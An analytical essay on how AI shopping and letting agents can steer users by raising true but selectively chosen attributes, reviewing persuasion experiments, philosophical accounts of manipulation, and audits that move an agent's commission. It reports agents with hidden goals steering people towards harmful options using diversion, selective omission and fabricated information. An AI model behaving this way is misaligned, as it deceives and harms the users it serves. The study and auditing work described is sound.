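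Of the eleven tactics, hedging most resembles the remark about the incinerator. The researchers' coding instructions include the example "some readers found the pacing slow". If a reader had asked only for a novel about the Second World War, this caveat would make them think about pace, which they hadn't raised, and count it against one book. But the instructions don't include a reader's request with the example, so it doesn't establish that an agent raised pace unprompted.

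Hedging also differs from raising a new attribute. The phrase "it's not for everyone" counts as hedging but names no attribute. An agent that tells a fan of fast thrillers that a book is slow is hedging about something the reader already cares about. An agent can also raise a new attribute to praise an option, as when it points out flat B's clean air. None of the eleven types separates attributes the reader had mentioned from those the agent brought up first. Salvi and colleagues plan to release their data, so other researchers could code the conversations to find out how often agents raise new attributes, though the result would still be a correlation.

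Flat descriptions rely on readers not questioning what the agent leaves out. Under open persuasion, the agent used an average of 67 more words for sponsored books than for the others. Few readers seem to have wondered why it had so little to report about four books out of five. This fits the earlier disclosure experiments, in which people were not sceptical enough when information was left undisclosed.

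When the researchers told the agents to be subtle, the gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, but the gap in hedging fell only from 55 to 38. One reason for the difference is that the subtle agents were also told to write descriptions of similar length. Another may be that a caveat can look like balanced advice. Changes in the eleven tactics together accounted for a little over half of the 20.5-point difference in success between open and subtle persuasion.

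### Steering people away from the best option

The book experiment could not test whether agents can talk people out of a better option, because the sponsored books were no worse than the rest. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* describes an experiment in which one option was best by design. The researchers randomly assigned 233 people to either financial or emotional problems, and to one of three GPT-4o agents. A neutral agent tried to help the user. A manipulative agent had the hidden goal of steering the user to a particular harmful option. A third agent had the same hidden goal and a list of established psychological tactics.

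Each person worked through three problems, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and each problem had four options. Besides the best option, the tracker problem included a product that might not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low initial price but subscription fees that would eventually exceed the budget. People rated all four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

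| Change after the conversation | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

People moved to a harmful option more often with the manipulative agents than with the neutral one. The difference was 0.64 to 0.68 on Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions on which 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The financial percentages in the paper's abstract differ slightly from those in its table (the abstract gives 35.8 for the neutral agent and 62.3 for the one with only a hidden goal), but the reported effect size matches the table. After the conversation, people who had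 talked to a manipulative agent rated its target option 0.34 to 0.68 standard deviations higher than people who had talked to the neutral agent, and rated the best option 0.54 to 0.84 lower.

The list of tactics made little difference to people's decisions, so an operator may not need to know anything about psychology to steer users. Giving the agent a goal can be enough. The list may, however, have made the agent's ulterior motives easier to notice. Among people with financial problems, 28.9 per cent mentioned signs of such motives in the agent with the list without being asked about them, compared with 13.2 per cent for the agent that had only a hidden goal and none for the neutral agent.

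The agent's most common tactics in financial conversations were pleasure induction, in 29.8 per cent of its responses, and diversion, in 23.1 per cent. It also used justification, urgency and, occasionally, fabricated information. Some of these tactics could involve an attribute the user hadn't raised. For example, an agent could mention a sleep monitor the buyer hadn't asked about, either to divert them from a subscription fee or to justify it. But the researchers counted only the tactics, so their percentages don't measure how often the agent introduced new attributes.

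Nearly a third of financial decisions moved to the best option after people talked to the neutral agent, which is encouraging for honest advisers. In the fitness tracker problem, a helpful agent might raise an attribute in the buyer's interest, such as what each tracker would cost over several years, which a buyer comparing initial prices could easily overlook. However, more than a quarter of financial decisions moved to a harmful option after people talked to the neutral agent, and the researchers suspect that biases in the model contributed.

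Each combination of agent and problem type had only about 39 people, and all the choices were hypothetical. People also worked from requests the researchers had written, so they had less reason to defend the priorities in them than, for example, a parent who wants clean air for a child with asthma. The agents could also see each person's answers to a personality questionnaire, which many operators would not have.

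### Choosing which true features to mention

Neither of these experiments controlled which attributes the agents mentioned. In *AI Realtor*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a system that selects true features of a home and writes a sales description around them. A model trained on property listings first scores, from 0 to 1, how well the facts about a home support each selling point, such as "convenient transportation". The system keeps the selling points that score at least 0.5.

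It then adjusts the scores to suit the buyer, who has already rated the importance of each feature. A feature qualifies if

s + c(r − r₀) ≥ 0.5

where s is its score, r is the buyer's rating, r₀ is a baseline rating and c sets how much the buyer's tastes count. Suppose storage scores 0.4 and c is 0.1. A buyer who rates storage two points above the baseline raises the total to 0.6, so the description can mention it. Finally, the system looks for selling points that are rare among similar homes nearby and passes them to the language model as surprising features. This search can pick out things the buyer never stressed.

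About 100 people who knew the Chicago housing market each compared ten pairs of home descriptions. For each pair, they saw photographs and basic facts about the home, then chose the description they preferred without knowing who or what had written either one. They preferred the system's description to a professional estate agent's 70 per cent of the time. On the Elo scale, a rating system best known from chess, the system scored 1,318, the professionals 947, and GPT-4o with only the facts about the home 1,052. By the researchers' formula, the gap between the system and the professionals would mean the system won 89 per cent of comparisons, so the 70 per cent measured directly is the more conservative estimate. The system's descriptions were about as accurate as the professionals', so made-up details do not explain why people preferred them.

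The buyers' comments suggest that mentioning rare features helped. One buyer liked a description because it pointed out that so much storage was unusual at that price. But another called the claim that a flat was in the "top 2%" for amenities nonsense. Style also mattered to one buyer, who rejected a professional's description because it was all in capitals.

Both descriptions in a pair were of the same home, so the experiment measured which text buyers preferred, not which home. A buyer might like a description that mentions storage because the detail is informative, without giving storage any more weight when choosing a home. Wu and colleagues also tested a version of the system without the surprising features, and the full system did better. Of the studies discussed here, this comparison comes closest to varying which attributes an agent mentions, but it adds or removes several features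 at once and still measures only which text people like.

One result suggests that buyers responded to attributes they had not called important. Wu and colleagues had a language model predict each buyer's choices from their stated preferences and some of their earlier choices, and the model was right 61.6 per cent of the time. It made some of its mistakes on buyers whose choices reflected preferences they hadn't stated, or contradicted ones they had. The descriptions may have reminded these buyers of something they already cared about, or given them a new preference.

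### What real conversations record

In all these experiments, the researchers set the agent's goal. Transcripts of ordinary conversations could in principle show what assistants do when nobody has given them a product to promote. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, examined 317 conversations from a database his company owns and found 67 in which someone wanted help with a purchase, most often a place to stay. In 52 of the 67, the assistant suggested options or places to buy, or stated a preference that depended on the user's needs.

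The user sent another message about the same purchase in only 18 of the 67 conversations. In the 47 messages in those conversations, no user reported that they had bought something, would buy it or had given up on buying. One user turned down the suggested hotels as too expensive and too far away, but may well have booked a different one. Tannenbaum points out that the transcripts are compatible with anything from no purchases to a purchase in every case.

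Transcripts can still show what an assistant wrote and in what order. A researcher could check whether the user or the assistant first mentioned each attribute, and whether the user asked about it afterwards. If a user who had asked only about price began asking about air quality as soon as the assistant mentioned it, that would be evidence that the remark had drawn their attention to it. It would not show whether the user had already been thinking about air quality, or whether they would have chosen differently without the remark.

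Surveys of purchases influenced by chatbots are easy to misread. Tannenbaum cites one by the marketing company Semrush, in which about 57.5 per cent of Americans who use AI said they had bought something because a chatbot recommended it. Almost the same share said a chatbot had led them to decide against a purchase. Neither figure measures the chance that a single conversation changes a decision. If that chance were only 5 per cent, someone who had 17 such conversations would have a 58 per cent chance of changing at least one decision.

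Tannenbaum's counts are uncertain because a single AI assistant chose and labelled the conversations, and no independent human coders checked its work. His company helps brands become more visible in AI answers, so it has a commercial interest in how researchers measure these effects. His main point, that transcripts rarely record what people decided, depends less on the exact counts.

### The missing measurement

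These four studies show that agents can steer people, but not how much of the steering comes from raising new attributes. None of them randomly varied whether the agent introduced one true attribute that the user had not raised, then measured how much weight it gained. Häubl and Murray came closer in one way by varying which attributes their agent asked about, but the agent also sorted the tents by those attributes.

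Choices alone can't show whether an agent changed the weight a user gives to an attribute. Suppose an agent mentions the incinerator and also praises flat B's commute, and the user then takes flat B. The user may have given pollution a weight above 0.18. Or the praise may have raised their rating of flat B's commute from 60 to 95, in which case flat B would win by 77.5 to 75 even if pollution had no weight. The persuading agents in the book experiment praised one option, criticised the others and appealed to the reader's tastes in the same conversation, so their success rate combines all of these effects.

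A direct test could give three groups of users the same request and the same two flats. The first group would hear nothing about pollution. The second would see each flat's distance from the incinerator in a plain table, next to the rent and commute. The third would see the same table, and the agent would also comment on the distance. A difference in choices between the first two groups would show the effect of learning the distance, and a difference between the last two would show the effect of the agent's emphasis. The last two groups could then choose between many more pairs of flats, letting researchers estimate how much weight each group gave to pollution without bringing it up beforehand.

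Such a test would need a lot of people. Salvi and colleagues planned for 400 people in each condition so that they could detect a difference of about 10 percentage points. A single remark would probably have less effect than a full sales pitch, and detecting a 5-point difference would take roughly 1,600 people in each condition.

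## When raising an attribute is persuasion and when it is manipulation

Suppose researchers ran that test and found that the agent's comment added 0.1 to the weight users give pollution. They still wouldn't know whether the agent had manipulated anyone, because a friend's reminder about a child's asthma might add just as much. To decide, they would need an account of what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

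Scholars agree more about rational persuasion and coercion than about manipulation, which lies between them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define rational persuasion as trying to influence someone by offering reasons they can think about and evaluate. Coercion limits someone's options until the only rational choice left is the one the coercer wants. According to Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, the standard scheme in bioethics treats everything between the two as manipulation. That seems too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives the example of dressing up for a job interview. A smart outfit gives an employer little reason to believe anything about how a candidate will work, but few people would call wearing one manipulation.

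### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as influencing someone's decisions "intentionally and covertly", by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". An influence is covert, or hidden, if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting their decision. People can usually notice what is influencing them and allow for it, but they can't do this with a hidden influence. Deception is one way to influence someone covertly, since it works by planting a false belief. Susser and colleagues don't count nutrition labels as manipulation, because labels help people to reflect. They think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level plausibly does manipulate its customers, though it may be justified.

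One difficulty is that some familiar forms of manipulation are obvious to the target. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly use guilt or temptation are usually trying to hide it and failing, but this doesn't fit the teenager. The philosopher Radim Belohrad proposes instead that manipulators must hide their real intentions but need not hide the influence. His proposal fits the example of the flats better, because any user can see that the agent has mentioned an incinerator.

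In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2016) defines an action as manipulative when it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's ability to reflect and deliberate before they choose. He objects to manipulation because it fails to respect people's autonomy and dignity, and because their choices may then serve the manipulator's welfare instead of their own. The definition doesn't specify how much deliberation is sufficient. Barnhill (2016) questions it in a commentary and discusses responses that properly involve no deliberation. A parent's alarm at a smoking chimney might be one such response. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, Sunstein describes manipulation more narrowly, as trickery that prevents people from deliberating, and includes hiding crucial information among its methods.

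The philosopher Robert Noggle judges an influence by the state of mind it is meant to produce. In 1996 he argued that beliefs, desires and emotions each have norms, and that to manipulate someone is to try to make theirs fall short of those norms. A belief falls short if it is false, and a person's attention falls short if they attend too much to something less relevant to the choice. He used this account in *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018) to argue that making a fact more salient is manipulative if its salience becomes disproportionate to its relevance and importance for the decision, but that highlighting a true and important fact is not. In 2025 he extended the account to pressure, arguing that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake and that someone who gives in to pressure makes the mistake of acting against their better judgement.

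Noggle's account applies most directly to raising a new attribute, because it recognises that a true statement can be manipulative through the attention it attracts. The account needs a standard for how much attention is too much. Noggle's 1996 version uses the influencer's own standard, so *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) calls it influencer-centred. Others, including Jason Hanna, use an objective standard. Suppose an operator believes that modern incinerators are harmless but has the agent mention the one near flat A to earn the commission. It turns out that the incinerator's filters are broken and the air near the flat is dangerous. This was attempted manipulation by the operator's own standard, because the agent drew the user's attention to something the operator considered irrelevant, but by the objective standard the user ended up paying attention to the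 right thing.

### Can an agent manipulate without intending to?

Under both Noggle's 1996 account and the hidden-influence account, manipulation requires an attempt or an intention. This is easy to identify if an operator instructs the agent to steer people towards flat B. It is harder if the operator only trained the agent to maximise commissions, and the agent came to mention incinerators because doing so happened to sell flats.

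Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, consider systems that may manipulate people although their designers never meant them to. They don't settle on a definition, but propose four dimensions along which definitions can differ:

| Dimension | What it means | In the flat example |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | The behaviour increases the reward the system receives in training | Training rewards the agent for each lease on flat B |
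| Intent | One can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects an objective | The agent picks pollution because it expects the remark to sell flat B |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences | The user doesn't know why the agent brought up pollution |
| Harm | The person would have been better off, on balance, without the action | The user would have been better off in flat A |

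Incentives, intent, covertness and harm are each difficult to build into a definition of manipulation. A system can have an incentive it never acts on, and a system with random settings could behave manipulatively by chance, without any incentive. Intent is hard to measure, but a definition without it would also cover one-off accidental harms that occur while a system tries out different behaviours. Covertness depends on which facts the user must be unaware of, such as the training process or the mere presence of an AI system. Judgements of harm depend on contested values. Carroll and colleagues also reject the cautious alternative of counting all intentional influence as manipulation, because it would include a program that orders maths exercises to help students learn more.

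Some philosophers deal with systems that have no intentions by dropping the requirement that manipulation be intentional. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes a problem for this approach. Someone accidentally gives a man called Daniel a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. The influence bypasses his reasoning, but the person hasn't manipulated him. A definition without intentions therefore needs some other way to exclude accidents.

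Michael Klenk, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thinks manipulators are negligent in that they influence people without caring whether their method reveals any reason to do what they want. An agent that mentions whatever sells flat B fits this description even if nobody planned the remark about the incinerator. One could also blame the designer for taking too little care. Marcia Baron's account of human manipulators supports this, since it requires only that they aim to get someone to do what they want and are reckless about how. Either proposal seems good enough for the flats. An operator who rewards an agent for commissions and never checks how it earns them shouldn't escape the charge of manipulation just because the agent has no mind.

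### Seven versions of the remark

We can apply these definitions to the two flats, though none of the philosophers discusses that example. In the table, the agent has no commission in the first version, discloses one in the second and hides one in the rest.

| What happens | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Faulty belief or attention (Noggle) |
|---|---|---|---|
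| The remark is true and the agent has no stake | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| The remark is true and the agent discloses its commission | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Only if the agent overstates the importance |
| The remark is true and the agent hides its commission | Probably manipulation | Probably manipulation | Depends on the attention it aims for |
| The difference in pollution is trivial, but the agent keeps stressing it | Unclear, since the user can see the repetition | Probably manipulation | Manipulation |
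| The agent raises pollution only when it hurts flat A | Manipulation | Probably manipulation | Depends on what it leaves out |
| The claim about pollution is false | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| The agent doesn't mention pollution, but its photograph of flat A shows smoke | Probably manipulation | Probably manipulation | Depends on whether the smoke is typical |

The accounts agree that an honest adviser persuades and a liar manipulates. A liar must know that the claim is false, or at least not care whether it is true. An agent that relies on an out-of-date map and reports an incinerator that closed last year has made an error rather than lied, though the error may harm the user as much as a lie would.

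The two accounts can lead to different conclusions when the agent discloses its commission. A user who knows about the commission can take it into account, so the influence is no longer hidden in the way that concerns Susser and colleagues. But the user may still give pollution too much weight. If the agent describes the incinerator in alarming detail to cause this, it is manipulating the user under Noggle's account, even though it disclosed the commission.

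When the agent hides the commission, the user sees the remark about pollution but not the reason for it. This is clearly manipulation on Belohrad's version of the covert account. It probably is on Susser and colleagues' version too, since the user can't easily find out why pollution came up and may wrongly infer, as Bob did about the eggs, that it is serious. Sunstein's verdict depends on whether the commission counts as crucial information, and Noggle's on whether the agent is trying to get the user to pay more attention to pollution than it deserves. If the incinerator really endangers the user's child, an agent can highlight it for entirely selfish reasons without drawing too much attention to it, though the user may still wrongly believe the agent is impartial.

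In the fourth version, the difference in pollution is trivial. Suppose the user would rate flat A at 88 for distance from pollution and flat B at 90. Flat A leads by 15 points on rent and commute, so pollution would need a weight of 15/17, or about 0.88, to reverse the choice. Nobody is likely to give it that much weight after calm thought. If repetition makes the user choose flat B, they have probably come to overestimate either the difference or its importance, and causing either mistake would count as manipulation on Noggle's account. The case is less clear under the hidden-influence account, because the user can hear the agent repeating itself but may not notice how the repetition affects them. Philosophers who treat manipulation as a kind of pressure could also object to the repetition as nagging.

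An agent that earns a commission on flat B may raise pollution only when it counts against flat A. Its remark can be identical to an honest agent's, but an honest agent would also mention an incinerator near flat B. A single user sees only one conversation and can't detect the pattern, so the influence is hidden. Moti Gorin, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia also discusses, gives the plainest explanation of what is wrong. He thinks manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. This agent chooses its remarks to earn the commission, so they match the user's reasons only by luck.

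The photograph is harder to judge. A user may notice the smoke without realising that it has put them off the flat, so the influence is plausibly hidden, and the picture prompts little deliberation. But graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which philosophers also discuss, don't seem obviously manipulative even when they give viewers no new information. If the chimney smokes on most days, the photograph shows the user something true and relevant that a more flattering picture would hide. But if the photographer waited weeks for one smoky morning, the photograph encourages the false belief that the chimney often smokes.

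Carroll and colleagues' dimensions help to separate these cases. Disclosing the commission reduces covertness but leaves the incentive in place, and hiding it doesn't always cause harm. For example, a user who would settle on a weight of 0.3 for pollution is 10.5 points better off in flat B, even if the agent mentioned the incinerator only to earn the commission. Someone who thinks that manipulation must be harmful would have to say that this agent did not manipulate the user. Most philosophers would probably disagree, because they accept that someone can be manipulated for their own good.

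### The case that a true remark respects the user

An operator could defend the remark with a short argument:

1. It is true that flat A is near a polluting incinerator.
2. Pollution is relevant to the choice of a home.
3. The user is free to ignore the remark.
4. The remark therefore leaves the choice to the user's own judgement, and so respects it.

True statements can mislead, which is a problem for the first premise. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't want you to board a plane and tells you about recent crashes. The crashes happened, but the suggestion that your flight is unusually dangerous is false. Similarly, a remark about the air near flat A suggests that the air near flat B is better, which may be false if flat B is beside a motorway.

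An agent can't mention everything, but that doesn't excuse it for leaving out the motorway because of the commission on flat B. The operator could argue that it does, much as defenders of nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forcing them) point out that a doctor has to mention either an operation's survival rate or its death rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers this argument with the example of Jones, who can't avoid bumping into other passengers on a crowded underground train but has no excuse for deliberately bumping a rival for the same job out of the door.

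Relevance, in the second premise, is a matter of degree. Pollution can be relevant enough to justify a weight of 0.1 but not 0.2, and in the flat example that difference decides the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a similar worry about nutrition labels. They are accurate and useful, but the decision to print nutrition facts may lead people to choose food for its effect on health instead of its taste.

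The operator can reasonably reply that only the user can decide how much clean air is worth, so no one else can say that the user's new weight of 0.2 is too high. This answers a critic who thinks there is a correct weight for everyone, but not one who appeals to the weight this user would give pollution after unhurried thought about all the attributes. If that weight is 0.1, the remark has led the user away from their own standard. The reply is much stronger for a first-time renter who has no settled weight to compare with 0.2. A critic would then have to object to how the agent chose the attribute, not to the resulting weight.

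The third premise is true in the sense that nothing stops the user from taking flat A. But to correct for the remark's effect on their judgement, they would have to know how large it was. Most of Mandel and Johnson's respondents denied any such effect, and people who suspect one may overcorrect. One could reply, as Susser and colleagues argue, that once people know about an influence, it becomes an ordinary part of their decision. That is a reason to disclose the commission, and doesn't help an operator who hides it. Even disclosure may not be enough, since in the book experiment a label and a warning did not significantly reduce the share of readers who chose the sponsored book.

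Someone could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because manipulators often depend on their target's judgement. Massimo Renzo argues that they exploit a person's capacity to act for reasons to make them respond to those reasons badly. According to Claudia Mills, a manipulator offers whatever reason will move the person, whether good or bad. The agent needs the user to think about pollution and draw a conclusion, so the fact that the user did this doesn't show that the agent respected their judgement.

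Sarah Buss gives the operator some support by arguing that manipulation usually leaves people able to make their own choices, so it doesn't deprive them of autonomy, and that much of it is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. Her critics can answer that false beliefs make people worse at achieving their own aims, which is a loss of autonomy in one sense. Courtship, her best example, is also a poor comparison for commission-driven advice, because people who fall in love often welcome a little artifice, while people looking for a flat have no similar reason to.

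The defence succeeds when the remark leads the user to give pollution no more weight than they would on reflection, and the agent would have made the remark even without the commission. The user then seems to have no grounds for complaint. An agent can meet one of these two criteria without meeting the other.

### Would the user endorse the new weight?

To apply the endorsement criterion, suppose the user learns about the commission, sees the same information about both flats and has time to think. They endorse the change if they would still give pollution at least the weight that led them to flat B. For example, if the remark raised that weight from 0 to 0.2, a user who would settle on 0.3 endorses the change, but one who would settle on 0.1 doesn't.

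This criterion allows for helpful remarks. The agent can speak first and change the user's ranking, so long as the user would stand by the result. Carroll and colleagues similarly suggest that recommender systems could ask users, after their preferences have changed, whether they approve of the change. They warn that platforms have conflicts of interest here. For example, a letting company would want its tenants to say they are glad they chose flat B.

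The main objection is that an agent can also shape the user's reflection. Franklin and colleagues point out that people often resolve conflicts between their preferences inconsistently, depending on their circumstances, the people around them and how someone presents the issue. An agent that offers to help the user think it over could ask them to imagine their daughter coughing at night, or to imagine standing on a crowded bus for an extra forty minutes every day. The user might sincerely endorse a high weight for pollution after imagining the first and a low weight after imagining the second.

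Specifying ideal conditions for reflection doesn't avoid this, because people disagree about which conditions are ideal. Many theorists choose full information, calm and plenty of time, but Franklin and colleagues note that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Someone like that might trust their first reaction to the chimney more than a judgment they reached after a week of working through a spreadsheet.

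The objection makes the criterion less certain, but still useful. If the user gives pollution roughly the same weight each time they discuss the flats with someone who earns no commission, the agent's framing probably isn't responsible for that weight. If the weight keeps changing, the criterion can't be used to tell whether the agent persuaded or manipulated the user. That seems right for a first-time renter who hasn't yet formed a preference that the agent's remark could distort.

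A more serious limit is that users can endorse a preference without endorsing how the agent produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. She may be grateful afterwards, and he may have been right to do it, but it would still have been better to find another way. Similarly, an agent could invent a story about toxic ash near flat A and happen to lead the user to choose a flat that suits them better. The user might endorse the weight they now give pollution and still be angry about the lie.

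### Would the agent have raised pollution against flat B?

The reversed-incentive criterion tests the agent's choice of topic. Suppose the agent still earns its commission on flat B, but the incinerator is near flat B instead of flat A. An agent that would still mention the incinerator is responding to a fact that matters to the user, while one that would keep quiet is responding to its commission.

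We can often test this with software by running the conversation again with the incinerator moved, whereas with a human letting agent we can only guess. The test also avoids much of the dispute about intentions, because it looks only at what the agent does. Carroll and colleagues discuss a related idea for detecting intent. If a system adapts its behaviour to maintain its influence over a person when circumstances change, that suggests its influence comes from planning. An agent that mentions the incinerator when it is near flat A, but brings up street noise instead when the incinerator is near flat B, would fit that pattern.

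Moving the incinerator is important because only checking whether the agent mentions pollution equally often for every flat could count against a good adviser. Such an adviser might warn people about bad air but not praise ordinary air, much as a surveyor reports damp but doesn't list the dry walls. They would still report the incinerator wherever it stood.

An operator could pass the test and still be biased. Suppose a company earns a commission on flats in clean suburbs but not on flats in the city, and it tells its agent to report pollution for every flat. If an incinerator were moved next to flat B, the agent would mention it. But the company chose pollution over, say, access to public transport because it knew which flats would benefit. Catching this bias requires testing the company's choice of rule as well as the agent's remarks, by asking whether the company would still have chosen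 pollution if the flats that earn it a commission were in the city.

An agent can also pass the test while giving bad advice. If it stresses every trivial difference in air quality, whichever flat benefits, users may pay far too much attention to pollution. The agent is then showing poor judgement, or perhaps the kind of negligence Klenk describes, rather than favouritism.

Failing the test isn't always manipulation either. Each character in *ChoiceMates* argues for one option, so none of them would volunteer a point against it, and the user knows this from the start. A letting agent who openly represents a landlord is in a similar position. Patricia Greenspan argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is because it violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. People don't expect the one-sidedness they would expect of an advocate from something that presents itself as their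 own assistant.

The two criteria detect different faults. The selfish agent whose user would settle on 0.3 fails the reversed-incentive criterion but passes the endorsement criterion. An honest agent that shows both distances in a plain table may pass the first and fail the second, if the figures give the user a focusing illusion and they later regret taking flat B. That user has a reason to want a better table, but it would be odd to accuse the agent of manipulating them. The reversed-incentive criterion is therefore better for judging whether an agent manipulated the user, provided that the agent claims to be impartial. The endorsement criterion is better for judging whether the user was worse off.

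### Preferences about one's own preferences

Neither criterion depends on whether the user wanted the agent to change their preferences. Some users would like to hear about attributes they have missed, while others have spent months deciding what they want and would like help finding it.

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) gives the example of a guilty pleasure, such as a film someone enjoys but wishes they didn't. A person can also dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves. Meta-preferences can also concern the future. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to start liking them, so as not to miss out on dishes that contain them.

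A renter might be drawn to fashionable postcodes but wish they cared less about status. An agent that mentions flat B's fashionable postcode would strengthen a preference this renter would like to lose. Mentioning clean air to a renter who wishes they took their health more seriously would strengthen a preference they would like to have. Both remarks might add the same weight to an attribute the renter hadn't raised. Ashton and Franklin argue that an analysis of causes alone can't distinguish welcome changes in preferences from unwelcome ones, so a recommender needs to learn people's meta-preferences, meaning which preferences they want to have. On this view, a system that blocked every change in preferences would also fail users who want to outgrow some of theirs.

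Franklin and colleagues distinguish ordinary preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation. To decide which changes are permissible, they consider people's preferences about both the process and the result, which they call preference-change preferences. They think people have strong reason to want a process that isn't manipulative, is meant to serve their interests and helps them towards their own goals. Learning is usually acceptable but subliminal influence isn't, and they cite an argument that this is because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. A user who cares about a child's asthma and took flat B because the agent told them about the incinerator can explain the choice correctly. If they really took it because the agent repeated the distance five times, they might give the same explanation and be wrong.

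Ashton and Franklin give more weight to permission than to secrecy. They think people can be manipulated by an influence they know about and understand, and that manipulation differs from self-development partly because the person hasn't permitted it. This puts them at odds with Susser and colleagues about the agent that discloses its commission, because that agent may still be manipulating a user who never agreed to a sales pitch.

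Ashton and Franklin suggest that if a recommender could predict how an item would change someone's preferences, it should ask them before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's contents so that they can avoid certain reactions. An agent can't ask permission to mention air quality without mentioning it. But it can ask at the start, without naming any features, whether the user would like to hear about ones they haven't listed. The user could agree on condition that the agent covers both flats and explains why it is raising each feature. They still wouldn't know which features the agent would raise, just as a filmgoer may know only that a film contains violence.

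An agent could manipulate a user while obeying their meta-preferences if it changed those meta-preferences first. It might talk for ten minutes about how responsible parents put health before convenience, wait for the user to agree, and only then mention the incinerator. The remark would now fit what the user wants to care about. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this possibility but say nobody yet knows how easy it would be. They cite work suggesting that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, though events such as a chronic illness can change them. A renter who has wanted to live more healthily for years is harder to manipulate this way than one who first considered the idea during the conversation.

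Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so a renter's faint wish to care less about postcodes isn't a reason to hide them. Carroll and colleagues add that it may be wrong to respect some meta-preferences at all. Keeping quiet can also be wrong. Baron describes manipulativeness as one of two opposite vices, the other being a failure to offer helpful advice or to stop someone from doing something very dangerous. If a user tells the agent to consider only rent and commute, that is a good reason not to bring up street noise, but a much weaker reason not to mention that flat A's boiler leaks carbon monoxide.

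## What could limit one-sided use of new attributes

A good safeguard should stop an agent from choosing attributes to suit its operator, but still let it warn the user that a boiler leaks carbon monoxide. Designers, auditors, users and lawmakers can each help with this, though few of the methods have been tested on people.

### Rules for how the agent raises an attribute

A simple rule would require an agent that raises an attribute for one flat to report it for every flat. Suppose flat B is far from the incinerator but next to a motorway. A user who hears only about the air near flat A might rate flat A 20 and flat B 90 for pollution, as before. If the agent also has to describe the air near flat B, the user might rate flat B 30 instead. B's lead on pollution would then fall to 10 points, and pollution would need a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.18 to put B ahead overall.

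The operator can get round this rule by choosing a convenient measure. Flat B does well on distance from the nearest incinerator but may do badly on fine particles in the air. The rule also doesn't cover attributes the agent never raises, so the agent can still omit that flat B lies on a flood plain. A checklist written by someone with no stake in the lease, such as a tenants' organisation, would help with both problems. The checklist would have to be short because people skim long lists.

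An agent can also explain why it is raising an attribute. "I'm mentioning air quality because you said your daughter has asthma" gives the user a reason they can check. If the agent says "I earn a commission if you take flat B", the user has reason not to assume that it raised pollution because the pollution is serious. In the tent experiment, a stated reason changed how long people searched, but "Sponsored" labels had little clear effect in the book experiment.

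A bigger problem is that the agent writes the explanation. An operator who instructs it to lease flat B can also instruct it to cite the user's health every time. A notice that separate software adds whenever a flat carries a commission would be safer, because it would depend on the contract instead of the agent's explanation.

Finally, the agent can let the user set the weight, for example with a slider for each attribute. It could also tell the user that flat B ranks first only if clean air counts for more than 18 per cent of the decision. The user then only has to decide whether clean air matters that much to them.

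However, the slider's starting position could influence the answer. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the behavioural science company BIT, tested how starting numbers affect estimates. People first judged whether the United States has more or fewer than 100 births a day, or more or fewer than 50,000, and then estimated the number. Among those without AI help, the median estimate was about 24,000 higher for people given the higher number, even though BIT had told everyone that the number was random. Renters probably know more about their own priorities than about American births, but a first-time renter may not have decided how much pollution matters. Flat B is ahead if the slider starts at one third, and flat A is ahead if it starts at zero. Asking the user to divide 100 points among the attributes would avoid suggesting a number.

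### An audit that moves the commission

To test whether the commission affects what the agent brings up, an auditor can repeat the user's request word for word and change only the line in the agent's instructions that puts the commission on flat B, so that it names flat A instead. This applies the reversed-incentive criterion by moving the money instead of the incinerator, so the facts about both flats stay the same.

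A language model's replies vary, so the auditor might run each version 100 times and count how often the agent is the first to raise each attribute. A third version, with no commission, shows what the agent does when neither flat pays. The results might look like these invented figures:

| Attribute the agent raises first | Commission on B | Commission on A | No commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incinerator near flat A | 82 | 15 | 80 |
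| Flood plain under flat B | 4 | 71 | 75 |
| Fast broadband in both flats | 31 | 29 | 30 |

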